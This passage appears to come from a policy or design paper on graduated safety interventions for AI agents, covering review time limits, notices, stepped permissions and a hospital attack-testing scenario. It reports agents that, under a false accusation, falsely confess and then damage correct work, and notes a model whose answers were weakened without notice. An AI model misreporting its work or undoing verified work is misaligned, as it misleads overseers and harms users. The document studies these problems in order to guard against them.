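The time limit at step 3 prevents a slow review from ending the session without anyone deciding to end it. Each step should also come with a notice. Fortune reported that Fable 5's answers were weakened without one.

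More steps would allow a closer fit, but they would take longer to apply. In Goldman's example, a moderator who spends a minute on each case needs ten more seconds to choose from a menu of remedies, which adds over 15% to the workload. Moderators may also choose differently from one another. Five steps are probably near the limit of what reviewers could apply consistently.

A safety intervention can reduce an agent's autonomy in smaller steps. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes separate permissions for reading, drafting, reversible changes, messages to outsiders and irreversible commitments. When confidence is low or the risk is high, the agent can switch from acting to assisting or asking. After a flag, the developer's agent could lose permission to run commands on the database but still write them for her to check. Waghmare and Sufi make a similar distinction. By default, their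 software asks for approval of any action that it doesn't classify as harmless or fully restorable.

The provider also needs to be careful how it tells an agent that something is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents facing a false accusation may confess and then damage correct work. Blocking rollbacks, deletions and similar steps until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time cut this over-correction by about 72%. Requiring the agent to find such evidence before undoing verified work was better at preventing false confessions, reducing their severity by about 57%. A mistaken safety flag is also a false accusation, so an agent that receives one should have to pass a similar check before it deletes anything.

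At turn 140, the developer would start on the first step. The system would ask where she planned to run the attack and whether the hospital had agreed. If she named the test server and the agent could confirm the address, the original model might help her straight away. If the provider wanted stronger proof, a weaker model would answer that one request, and she could return to the allergy module at turn 141 with the original model and her whole history.

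If she instead told the agent to attack the live patient-record system, the provider should go directly to the pause. The provider would block the command, bring any database change to a safe stopping point and save the session. A reviewer would then have an hour to find out whether the hospital had authorised the test. During that time, the developer could still read everything she had built.
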